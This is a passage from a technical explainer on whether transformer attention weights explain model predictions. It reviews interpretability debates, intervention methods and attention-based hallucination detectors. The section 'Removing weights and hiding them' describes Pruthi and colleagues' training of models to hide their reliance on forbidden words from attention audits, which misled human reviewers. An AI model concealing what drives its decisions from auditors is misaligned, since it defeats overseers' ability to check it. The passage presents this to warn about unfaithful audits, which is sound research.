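Row $i$ of $R$ estimates the share that each input token contributed to the final vector at position $i$, and the shares sum to 1. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains each entry of the matrix product as a sum over the paths from an input token to the final vector, where the value of a path is the weights along it multiplied together.

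The soup review shows the effect. The table gives invented weights for two layers and leaves out the other words, so "cold" can attend only to itself.

| | On "cold" | On the comma | On "so" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from the comma | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Layer 1, from "so" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2, from "so" | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

After halving these weights and adding one half for each position's own vector, three paths lead from "so" back to "cold":

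$$0.025 \times 1 + 0.425 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.05 = 0.22$$

The middle term, the path through the comma, supplies 0.17 of the total. Rollout therefore gives "cold" more than four times its raw weight in layer 2.

The result depends heavily on assuming that attention and the residual connection each supply half of the new vector. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) writes the general form as $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha A^{(l)}$, with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ for rollout. Setting $\alpha = 1$ ignores the residual connection and would give "cold" 0.74 instead of 0.22. In a real model, this balance differs between layers and tokens.

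Rollout also uses only the attention weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that it leaves out the value and output matrices, the normalization and the feed-forward layers. A sink with a tiny value vector therefore counts as much as an informative word with the same weight. In deep models with a causal mask, this error can dominate the result. The paper on the Dobrushin bound describes rollout as a random process that moves between positions, one step per layer. Suppose every position after [BOS] gives it 0.60 of its weight in each of 12 layers. The process then moves to [BOS] with probability 0.30 at each step and can never leave, because [BOS] can attend only to itself. The chance of not reaching [BOS] in 12 steps is $0.7^{12}$, or 1.4 per cent, so rollout would attribute 98.6 per cent of every later vector to [BOS].

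The same 2020 paper proposes a second method, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the largest possible flow from a final vector to an input token. In the soup example, "cold" gets 0.475, because a path carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reports that these methods agree better than raw attention with importance scores based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input. It also states rollout's assumption that the layers combine the identities of the input tokens linearly according to the weights. Rollout corrects for some of the mixing between positions, but it can't show that a word affected the answer. Since all its shares are positive, it also can't show that a word counted against the answer.

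### The debate of 2019 and 2020

The debate over whether attention explains a model's prediction was most intense in 2019 and 2020. Nearly all the experiments used small classifiers built on recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced, so the figures below don't describe current models. A typical classifier read a text forwards and backwards, updating a hidden state at each word. It then averaged the states, weighted by a single attention row, and used the average to classify the text, for example as a positive or negative film review.

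Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked words by attention, by gradients, and by how much the prediction changed when the word was deleted. They then compared the attention ranking with each of the other two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means that two rankings put 70 per cent of word pairs in the same order.

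Across twelve tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and the average τ between attention and the effect of deleting a word ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Replacing the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately raised the agreement with gradients to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the recurrent network had spread information across hidden states, so the weights on those states no longer matched the words.

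Jain and Wallace acknowledged that τ could also be low because many unimportant words are ranked in random order. They argued that this noise should affect every comparison equally, yet gradients and deletion agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

The second test kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model gave much of its attention to "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006, and a search found weights that emphasized other words, such as "was", but gave the same prediction of 0.01. Across the datasets, the search often found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The main exception was diabetes detection in hospital records. When the model predicted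 that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights often changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

Brunner and colleagues showed why alternative weights exist in transformers too. Suppose the value vector at "is" equals the average of those at "the" and "France", and a head gives "the" a weight of 0.10, "is" 0.20 and "France" 0.20. Moving the weight on "is" equally to the other two words changes the weights to 0.20, 0 and 0.30 but leaves the output the same. Such alternatives exist whenever the text has at least two more tokens than the head's value vectors have components, except in special cases such as when all the weight is on one token. BERT's value vectors have 64 components, so for a text of 512 tokens an analyst could vary the weights in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output.

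"Effective attention" subtracts the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the head's output. In BERT, it differed more from raw attention on longer texts, and the peak on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared. Effective weights can be negative, so their entropy is undefined.

### Weights that a model could learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, after detaching the weights from the parameters that compute them. The average film review in their data had 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to preserve one output. A second explanation also doesn't make the original false, since attention may provide one of several.

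Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by fixing the weights at equal values. On telling hockey from baseball posts, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, only from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Changing the weights in the first task gives little evidence about whether attention explains the output, because the model hardly needs to choose them. They also retrained the model from different random starting points. On diabetes records labelled negative, attention varied considerably between these runs, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found there were less surprising than they seemed.

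Next they trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions with different attention. Its loss was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where the first term measures how far the predictions of the new model $a$ lie from those of the original $b$, and the second rewards a difference between their attention weights. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the weights further apart.

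This produced less extreme weights than the search for each text, but such models did exist. On film reviews, one model's weights had a divergence of 0.615 from the original weights (the maximum is 0.693), and its F1 of 0.905 was close to the original's 0.902. On diabetes, a similar divergence reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. How far the attention weights can change without lowering F1 therefore depends on the task.

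Their last test used the weights of both models to guide a simpler classifier, which processes each word without its context. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
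| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were far more useful than the alternative ones. The exception was Anemia, perhaps because its alternative weights stayed closer to the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights from ordinary training contain meaningful information about which words matter.

That conclusion is sound, but it concerns words that are useful for the task, and the original model may have relied on other words. The second model may also have moved information between its hidden states, so that its weights suited those states but not individual words. The reply shows that learned attention is far from arbitrary, but not that a prediction depends on the words with the highest weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a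 decision.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later applied the same training method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to produce models with different attention. This failure is weak evidence, but it fits the view that attention can vary less when the answer depends on a specific part of the text.

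### Removing weights and hiding them

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard by asking only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the prediction, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set chosen attention weights in trained classifiers to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and recorded whether the predicted class changed.

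In models that attended over the sentences of a document, removing the highest attention weight changed the decision in only about 9 to 14 per cent of documents across four datasets. In 84 to 90 per cent, neither removing the highest weight nor removing a random one changed it. But the highest weight usually had more effect than a random one, so attention carried some information about which sentences mattered.

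They then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model that mixed context before the attention layer, the number of documents on which ranking by gradients needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number on which ranking by attention did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. The decision also changed after fewer removals when each word's vector drew only on close neighbors rather than on the whole text. Both comparisons fit Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing.

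Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide the words they used. If $m$ is the total weight on a list of forbidden words, they added the penalty

$$-\lambda \ln(1-m)$$

to the training loss. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight of 0.50 on forbidden words costs 0.69 and a weight of 0.01 costs 0.01, so the model gains by moving attention elsewhere.

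One test added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and penalised BERT for attending to the review, the only source of information about the sentiment. Before the penalty, BERT's accuracy was 90.8 per cent, and the head that attended most to the review gave it 96.2 per cent of its weight. Afterwards, no head gave the review more than about 0.001 per cent, yet accuracy was still 90.2 per cent. Accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent when the review was removed, so the penalised model must still have used the review.

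The smaller models show how this is possible. A recurrent network had copied information from the gendered pronouns into neighboring hidden states. It still identified the gender in over 99 per cent of biographies when Pruthi and colleagues set its remaining attention weights on those pronouns to zero after training. Another model, which could not copy information before the attention layer, offset the low weights by making the pronouns' vectors longer.

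They then showed three graduate students the attention of classifiers that distinguished surgeons from other physicians and relied partly on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. They rated the words highlighted by the manipulated attention as nearly as trustworthy (2.67 versus 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). The experiment had only three participants, but it illustrates the risk of auditing a model by its attention weights.

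### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person and faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. The manipulated attention was plausible but not faithful. Much of the disagreement between Jain and Wallace on one side and Wiegreffe and Pinter on the other came from using "explanation" in these two senses. If an explanation only has to be plausible, one prediction can have several, and people have to judge how convincing each one is. If it has to be faithful, it must identify the inputs that led to the prediction, so it is a serious problem when very different attention weights give the same prediction.

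Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured faithfulness and plausibility separately. For faithfulness, they masked one word at a time to find the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, then recorded its rank by attention weight, counting from the highest. For plausibility, they looked for the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for the sentiment, or asked people to judge the highlighted words.

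On one task, ordinary attention did not focus on the words the model relied on. When the attention weights were trained to match the words annotators had chosen, performance improved by 4 to 8 points and attention became a better guide to what the model used. Attention can therefore be both plausible and faithful, at least when it is trained to be.

Training a classifier does not require its hidden states to preserve the identity of each word. As another remedy, Tutek and Šnajder tried to make the network preserve it, for example by adding the word's embedding to the hidden state or by also training the network to fill in masked words. They argue that such changes make attention a more faithful explanation of recurrent models' predictions. Transformers already have a similar feature because the residual stream starts from the word's embedding, but they also have many more layers that can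 overwrite it.

### What carries over to current models

Attention was in one respect easier to interpret in the old classifiers, because they had a single attention row whose weighted average went almost straight to the output. A language model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and most are followed by further layers that can transform or cancel a head's output. In transformers, too, a weight on a position is not simply a weight on the word there, though for a different reason, which is that attention itself mixes information between positions.

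Other results from classifiers apply less well to text generation. Many sets of attention weights can preserve the single number that a two-class classifier outputs, but preserving the probabilities of an entire vocabulary is much harder. In Serrano and Smith's test, an intervention counts only if it changes the predicted class, whereas in text generation almost any intervention could change some token. Pruthi and colleagues trained their models to hide their reliance on certain words. Their result shows that a model can rely on a word that has a low weight, but not how often this happens with ordinary training.

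More recent tests include transformers. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether the most heavily weighted input supports the prediction. They removed that input and recorded a violation if the model's confidence rose, since this meant the input had been counting against the answer. The table gives the share of violations on restaurant and business reviews, news topics and questions about images.

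| Measure of importance | Reviews | News | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The gradient here measures how the output responds to a small change in the attention weight, so it can be negative. Multiplying the weight by the length of the input's vector did not help much, because a length has no sign. In LXMERT, a transformer that processes text and images, both raw attention and this product had violations in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the sign were random.

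The test counts tiny and large rises in confidence equally as violations, so the percentages don't measure how misleading the weights were. They do show that an input with a high weight quite often opposes the answer, so copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of the word it attends to, is not an isolated case. Violations also became more frequent as Liu and colleagues added layers.

The removal tests by Cunningham and Muça Cirone in 2026 suggest the same for larger language models. But Kamath and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers by changing what selected heads matched. Attention can help cause an answer, and specific heads can show where the relevant information came from, but the researchers knew this only because they had intervened.

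### Ways to intervene

A researcher can intervene on the text or inside the model. Four common interventions test different things in the worked row at "city", where the head gives "France" a weight of 0.20.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What can still affect the output |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes "France" from the text | The gap in the sentence and the new positions of later words |
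| Replacement | Writes "Spain" instead | Everything that the two words have in common |
| Blocking attention | Sets the score for "France" to minus infinity in chosen heads | Information from "France" that other positions already hold |
| Zeroing the value | Sets the value vector of "France" to zero in chosen heads | The same stored information, and the weight that "France" still takes from others |

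Blocking and zeroing leave the head with different outputs. Blocking "France" increases the remaining weights by a quarter, so [BOS] rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and each minor word from 0.033 to 0.042. If "France" is zeroed instead, the other weights stay the same and the head loses only that word's contribution. Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights to keep the average from shrinking towards zero in a way that never occurred during the classifier's training.

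The result also depends on how much attention the researcher blocks. If only the last position stops attending to "France", it can still get information about the country through "is" or a comma. To prevent this, the researcher has to block attention to "France" from all later positions, in all heads and layers. This is nearly the same as deleting the word, except that the other tokens keep their positions.

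Researchers can intervene on whole heads in the same ways. As Kadem and Zheng explain, they can set a head's output to zero or replace it with the head's average output over many texts. Suppose a head's output in one direction is always close to 5 and varies by 0.1 with the input. Setting it to zero also removes the constant, and later layers may fail because they were trained with it present. Using the average keeps the constant and removes only the part that depends on the text.

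### How interventions mislead

Deleting "France" produces "The capital of is the city", and a change in the prediction may come from the broken grammar as well as the missing country. Intervening inside the model keeps the text normal but can create vectors that are just as unnatural. Liu and colleagues therefore used three methods, cutting the word out, replacing it with a mask token and setting its attention to zero, and averaged the results. Reporting the results separately would also show where the methods disagree, which suggests that the effect depends on how the word is removed.

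Replacing "France" with "Spain" keeps the sentence natural, but it tests only whether the output depends on which of the two countries is named. The output might depend on having some country name there, but not on which of the two it is. Deleting "France" would then change the output, but replacing it with "Spain" would not.

The opposite error occurs when another part of the model can compensate. In a hypothetical model, head A adds 2 to the score of "Paris". Head B normally adds nothing, but adds 1.8 when A has no output.

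| Heads removed | Score added to "Paris" |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| A | 1.8 |
| B | 2.0 |
| A and B | 0 |

Both heads seem nearly useless when tested one at a time. Removing A while holding B at its original output would instead give a loss of 2, which is A's direct effect. Both figures are correct, since the loss of 0.2 is the effect of removing A from the running model and the loss of 2 is what A contributes when it is present. The compensation by copy suppression heads in GPT-2 Small shows that such effects can be large in real models.

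The text itself can contain backups too. If two passages both name Paris as the capital, deleting either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, and the researcher might conclude that the model ignored both. Keeping only one passage at a time, with everything else deleted, would show that each is enough. The same problem affects two criteria from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. Removing the parts identified as important in an explanation should affect the model's output considerably, and removing the parts identified as unimportant should affect it little. Kadem and Zheng point out that such criteria rest on the assumption that each part has the same effect whether or not the others are present. Backups violate that assumption, and so does normalization, which rescales the whole vector when one part changes.

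Testing combinations solves the problem in principle but quickly becomes impractical as the text gets longer. Ten sentences have 1,024 possible subsets, and a text of 100 words has more than $10^{30}$. Serrano and Smith could not search for the smallest set that changes a decision, so they compared rankings instead. If another ranking changes the decision with fewer removals, the set selected by attention is not the smallest. Even if none does, a smaller set may exist that none of the rankings would select.

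### Fitting attention to the results of interventions

Interventions are more reliable than attention weights, but they need at least one extra run for each part of the text tested, whereas the original run already produces the attention weights. A researcher can combine the two by running interventions on some prompts, finding which heads' weights predicted the results, and then using those heads' weights on new prompts.

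Write $a_h(S)$ for the weight that head $h$ gives to a passage $S$. The simplest version predicts the effect of removing the passage as

$$\hat\Delta(S) = \sum_h w_h\, a_h(S)$$

and chooses the coefficients $w_h$ that best match the measured effects. In the invented example below, the effect is the fall in the log-probability of the model's answer.

| Passage removed | Measured effect | Weight in head A | Weight in head B | Average weight |
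|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The average weight is highest for the third passage, which has no effect. With a coefficient of 5 for head A and 0 for head B, the formula reproduces all three measurements. A real fit needs many more passages than heads, or it will fit noise in the data. Any flaw in the interventions also affects the fit. For example, if two passages support the same answer, removing only one has no effect, and the fit gives low coefficients to heads that attend to them. The coefficients also may not hold for other kinds of prompt, a problem that Kawasaki and Lee's classifier also had.

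Researchers can intervene on whole sentences in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Deleting a sentence from the middle of a solution leaves later sentences that refer to a missing step. Resampling avoids this by letting the model write a new continuation. Suppose 40 of 100 continuations reach the right answer if they start just before a certain sentence, and 85 of 100 if they start just after it. Including that sentence raises the success rate by 45 percentage points, and the model could have written every text in the comparison. The result doesn't show whether the model attended to the sentence when it wrote the answer, since the sentence may have affected the answer through the steps that followed. Blocking attention to the sentence from later positions tests whether that attention matters.

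Attention can help researchers choose which sentences to test. They can look for heads that give a few sentences far more weight than the others, for example by computing the kurtosis of the weights. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the weights' distances from their mean, measured in standard deviations. With ten sentences, it is 8.1 if one weight stands out from nine equal ones, and 1 if five are equally high and five equally low. But kurtosis doesn't depend on the size of the difference. A head that gives one sentence 0.91 and the others 0.01 each scores 8.1, and so does a head that gives one sentence 0.109 and the others 0.099 each. Researchers should therefore check the weights themselves before generating a hundred continuations to test a sentence.

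## Predicting wrong answers from attention metrics

Researchers can also train a detector on answers labeled right or wrong, fitting a separate coefficient for each attention head. This requires no interventions and is the most successful use of attention metrics so far. The resulting detectors rank right answers above wrong ones far better than chance and add little computation to running the model. But the signs of the coefficients differ from head to head, so the detectors' success doesn't support a general rule such as "focused attention means a reliable answer".

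### The lookback ratio

A model can invent a detail in a summary even when the article in its prompt contains the correct facts. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, call this a contextual hallucination. They suspected that it depends on how much the model attends to the article rather than to its own recent output. For each head and each new token, they compute the average weight per context token, $A_{\text{context}}$, and the average weight per token generated so far, $A_{\text{new}}$. The lookback ratio is

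$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

If a head spreads its attention evenly, the ratio is 0.5 at any length, because both terms are averages per token. If a head instead puts 0.80 of its weight on a context of 400 tokens and 0.20 on the 20 tokens written so far, the averages are 0.002 and 0.010. The ratio is then 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.010), or 0.17, even though most of the weight is on the context. If the shares are the same after 80 new tokens, the ratio is 0.44. An attention sink in the context also raises the ratio. If the context's 0.80 includes 0.60 on the first token, leaving that token out lowers the ratio after 20 new tokens from 0.17 to 0.05.

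The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of the answer and combines the averages by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{supported}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_h w_h\,\overline{\mathrm{LR}}_h + b\Big)$$

$\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, as in the gate formula, and training sets the coefficients $w_h$ and the constant $b$. To produce the training data, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 summarized 1,000 news articles and used documents to answer 2,655 questions. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported passages in these summaries and answers, and it agreed with human judgments in 97 per cent of a small sample. The table gives the AUROC of the detector and of a similar classifier that uses the model's internal vectors at layer 28.

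| Text tested | Trained on | Tested on | Lookback ratios | Internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked stretches | Questions | Questions | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Marked stretches | Questions | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Marked stretches | Summaries | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Marked stretches | Summaries | Questions | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Questions | Questions | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Questions | Summaries | 0.66 | 0.58 |
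| Windows of 8 tokens | Summaries | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Summaries | Questions | 0.66 | 0.59 |

In practice, nobody marks where an error begins and ends before a detector runs, so the fixed windows are the more realistic test. With them, the internal vectors work better on the training task and the lookback ratios on a new task, but 0.66 is a weak result.

More attention to the context counted towards a supported answer in some heads and against one in others, which contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis. When Chuang and colleagues trained on questions and tested on summaries, a classifier using the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign scored 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the 100 most positive heads and 0.74 for the 100 most negative. They suggest that the negative heads keep the answer consistent with what the model has already written,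 but they did not test this.

Each coefficient also applies to a particular head, so a detector is hard to move to another model. Chuang and colleagues ran the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the smaller model's answers and fitted a regression to predict the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. The smaller model's detector then scored 0.81 on questions answered by the larger model, compared with 0.93 for a detector trained directly on the larger model.

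In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) show why some translation of this kind is necessary. They compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, on the same hallucinated token. The lookback ratios at matching positions had a correlation of 0.04, so head 13 of layer 30 in one model is no guide to the same head in the other. Their detector is a neural network that ignores the order of the heads within a layer. It learns from labelled answers of several models and then works on a new model without further labels. Across 16 models and six datasets, it beat the best alternative by up to 14 points of AUROC, but it also uses token probabilities, so the improvement can't be attributed to attention alone.

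Lookback ratios can also improve a model's output. At each step, Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 propose eight continuations of eight tokens each and kept the one with the best detector score. On a news summarization task that the detector hadn't been trained on, the share of faithful summaries rose from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent. The method selects among continuations without changing any attention weights, so the improvement confirms that the score predicts errors but doesn't show whether low attention to the article caused them.

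### Head Entropy

*Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) introduces Head Entropy, a method that uses only how widely attention spreads, unlike the lookback ratio, which depends on where attention falls. The method computes the 2-Rényi entropy of each attention row and averages it over the tokens of the question, the written reasoning or the answer, giving one number per head. A logistic regression combines these numbers, with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients that sets many of them to exactly zero.

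They tested two Llama and three Qwen3 models on three sets of questions. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions with no accompanying text, HotpotQA contains questions that require combining information from supplied passages, and MedMCQA contains multiple-choice medical questions. For each set, they trained the detector on 50,000 questions and tested it on other questions from the same set. They also trained it on one set and tested it on the other two. The table gives the average AUROC.

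| Model | Head Entropy, same set | Lookback ratio, same set | Head Entropy, other sets | Lookback ratio, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The 8.5% gain on new domains reported in the abstract is relative. The AUROC rises by 0.06, from 0.70 to 0.76. The increase is about 0.1 for the two smaller Qwen models and 0.01 for the largest.

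The drop in AUROC on new domains means that a detector misses more wrong answers and flags more right ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.88, a threshold can catch 80 wrong answers while flagging 180 right ones, so 31 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong. At 0.76, the corresponding threshold catches 69 wrong answers and flags about 280 right ones, so only 20 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong.

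Head Entropy can predict wrong answers to some extent before the model has written anything. Using only the attention rows of the question, including any supplied passages, its average AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.63 for a classifier on the model's internal vectors. It was 0.79 on TriviaQA and MedMCQA but only 0.60 on HotpotQA. Ostmeier and colleagues suggest using such a score to send doubtful questions to a stronger model before generating an answer. But a score from the question alone can't reflect the content of the answer, and it may reflect the question's length, which the classifier can estimate because a diffuse head's entropy grows with the length of the text.

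The paper acknowledges that measures that don't learn from labelled answers did much worse and varied from dataset to dataset, which limits what its results show about attention metrics in general. On the medical questions with the smaller Llama model, for example, an earlier attention score, LLM-Check, reached only 0.52, while Head Entropy reached 0.72. The average token probability, which also needs no labels, reached 0.68 in the same test, so a developer without thousands of labelled answers might do better with generation confidence than with an unweighted attention score.

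Ostmeier and colleagues also concede that high entropy is evidence for a correct answer in some heads and against it in others, and they can't fully explain why. For example, a hypothetical detector with two heads could subtract the entropy of head A from the entropy of head B and turn the difference into a probability.

| | Entropy of head A | Entropy of head B | Average | Predicted chance of a right answer |
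|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Second answer | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.12 |

Both answers have the same average entropy, but the detector gives them opposite predictions. The success of such a detector therefore doesn't show that low entropy means a good answer, and a dashboard that averages entropy over heads discards the differences the detector uses. The sign of a coefficient is also hard to interpret, because when the entropies of two heads usually rise and fall together, the regression can give one head a negative coefficient to correct for the other.

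The theory behind Head Entropy predicts a simpler pattern than the experiments found. Ostmeier and colleagues reason that training keeps changing unstable attention patterns until they disappear, so patterns that survive should reflect well-learned associations. They measure instability by how strongly an attention row $p$ responds to a change in its scores, which the following matrix describes:

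$$J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

The paper incorrectly states that the size of $J$, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, always rises with 2-Rényi entropy. Going from two equal weights to eight raises the entropy from 0.69 to 2.08 nats but lowers the size from 0.50 to 0.33. The sum of the diagonal entries, $1-\sum_j p_j^2$, does rise with the entropy, so a version of the argument based on that sum might work. The paper uses the argument only as motivation, and the measured AUROCs don't depend on it.

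### Distance from even attention

Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each row lies from even attention. For a row over $T$ positions with Shannon entropy $H$, this divergence is

$$D = \ln T - H$$

The divergence from even attention is zero when all positions have equal weight and $\ln T$ when one position holds all the weight. In the worked row at "city", it is 2.08 − 1.31 = 0.77 nats. At a fixed length, it contains the same information as entropy, but it grows as the text gets longer. If a head always divides its weight equally among four tokens, the divergence rises from 5.5 nats at 1,000 positions to 7.6 at 8,000.

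A logistic regression combines one average per head, as in Head Entropy. Across three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K mathematics problems. The TruthfulQA result is the least reliable because each run had only 272 questions and the predicted probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

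On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the detector scored 0.78 and semantic entropy scored 0.70. Van Dijk took the semantic entropy figure from another paper, and semantic entropy uses no labels, so the comparison favors the trained detector. On TriviaQA with the smallest model, a published classifier that uses internal vectors did slightly better than attention divergence (0.85 against 0.84).

The signal is spread across many heads. Removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients and retraining raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.86 to 0.87, so the other heads contained much the same information. No head was selected on all four datasets, and no combination of layer and head number was selected in all three models. No detector was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

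The direction of the effect is also a reason not to assume a general rule. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to contain extremely concentrated attention rows, contrary to van Dijk's initial intuition that reliable knowledge goes with concentrated attention and uncertainty with diffuse attention. Some heads may focus on a misleading word, as the paper suggests, or they may be idle, with their weight on an attention sink.

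### Weighting token probabilities by attention

Attention can also improve generation confidence. The mean log-probability of an answer counts every token equally, although the answer's correctness may depend on one name. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, replace the plain mean with a weighted one:

$$C = \sum_i w_i \ln p(s_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_n a_n}$$

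Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $a_i$ is the attention it receives in a second pass. The prompt for this pass contains the question, the model's answer and a request to judge whether the answer is correct. The method uses only the attention weights from the last token of this prompt to the answer tokens, not the model's judgment.

The next table compares two made-up answers to a question about the capital of France. Both answers have attention weights of 0.1 for each of the first three words and 0.7 for the city.

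| | "The capital is Lyon" | "That would be Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Equal weights | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Attention weights | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The last two rows give $e^C$, a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities. With equal weights, we can't tell whether a low value comes from doubt about the city or from an unusual opening word. With the attention weights we can, but only because the model gave "Lyon" a low probability. If it had given that word a probability of 0.9, no choice of weights could have revealed the mistake.

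Choosing the heads requires labelled answers here too. Lin and colleagues computed the confidence score for each head on 1,000 questions and kept the ten heads whose scores best separated right answers from wrong ones. They tested LLaMA 2, Mistral and Gemma on three question-answering datasets. Compared with equal weights, the AUROC rose by 0.8 to 5.6 points across all nine combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was from 71.1 to 76.7, for Mistral on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. An earlier method, which deletes one token at a time and uses a second model to judge how much the meaning changes, reached 72.6 with the same model and dataset.

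When the heads were chosen on a dataset of conversations about a supplied text, the gains on the other two datasets fell to between 0.7 and 1.7 points and varied more between runs. A simpler version skips the second prompt and uses the attention at the end of the original answer. It did nearly as well when the heads were chosen on the same dataset it was tested on, but sometimes did worse than equal weights when they were chosen on a different one.

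Lin and colleagues also asked when, who and what about the same sentence on the Moon landing. Attention to the date, the people or the event increased when the question was about it, so the weights are more than an arbitrary fit. They acknowledge that in individual cases the chosen heads emphasize words a person would consider unimportant. The weights can still improve the ranking of answers without explaining each answer.

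### What the detector may have learned

A detector can predict errors without any information about the particular answer. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model answers 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones correctly. A detector that only tells easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.81, but within either group it does no better than guessing. Using question tokens alone, Head Entropy scores 0.74 and van Dijk's detector scores 0.77 on TriviaQA. These scores could therefore come entirely from recognizing hard questions.

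Attention varies with problem difficulty. Usama and Chang (*Convergence Without Understanding*, 2026) averaged attention entropy over all heads and layers of six models and compared it with how many of 14 models solved each problem. They report correlations between −0.41 and −0.48 and conclude that hard problems produce more diffuse attention. The negative sign fits this conclusion only if a higher "difficulty" score means that more models solved the problem, which is how the paper sorts its problems. These correlations account for 17 to 23 per cent of the variance.

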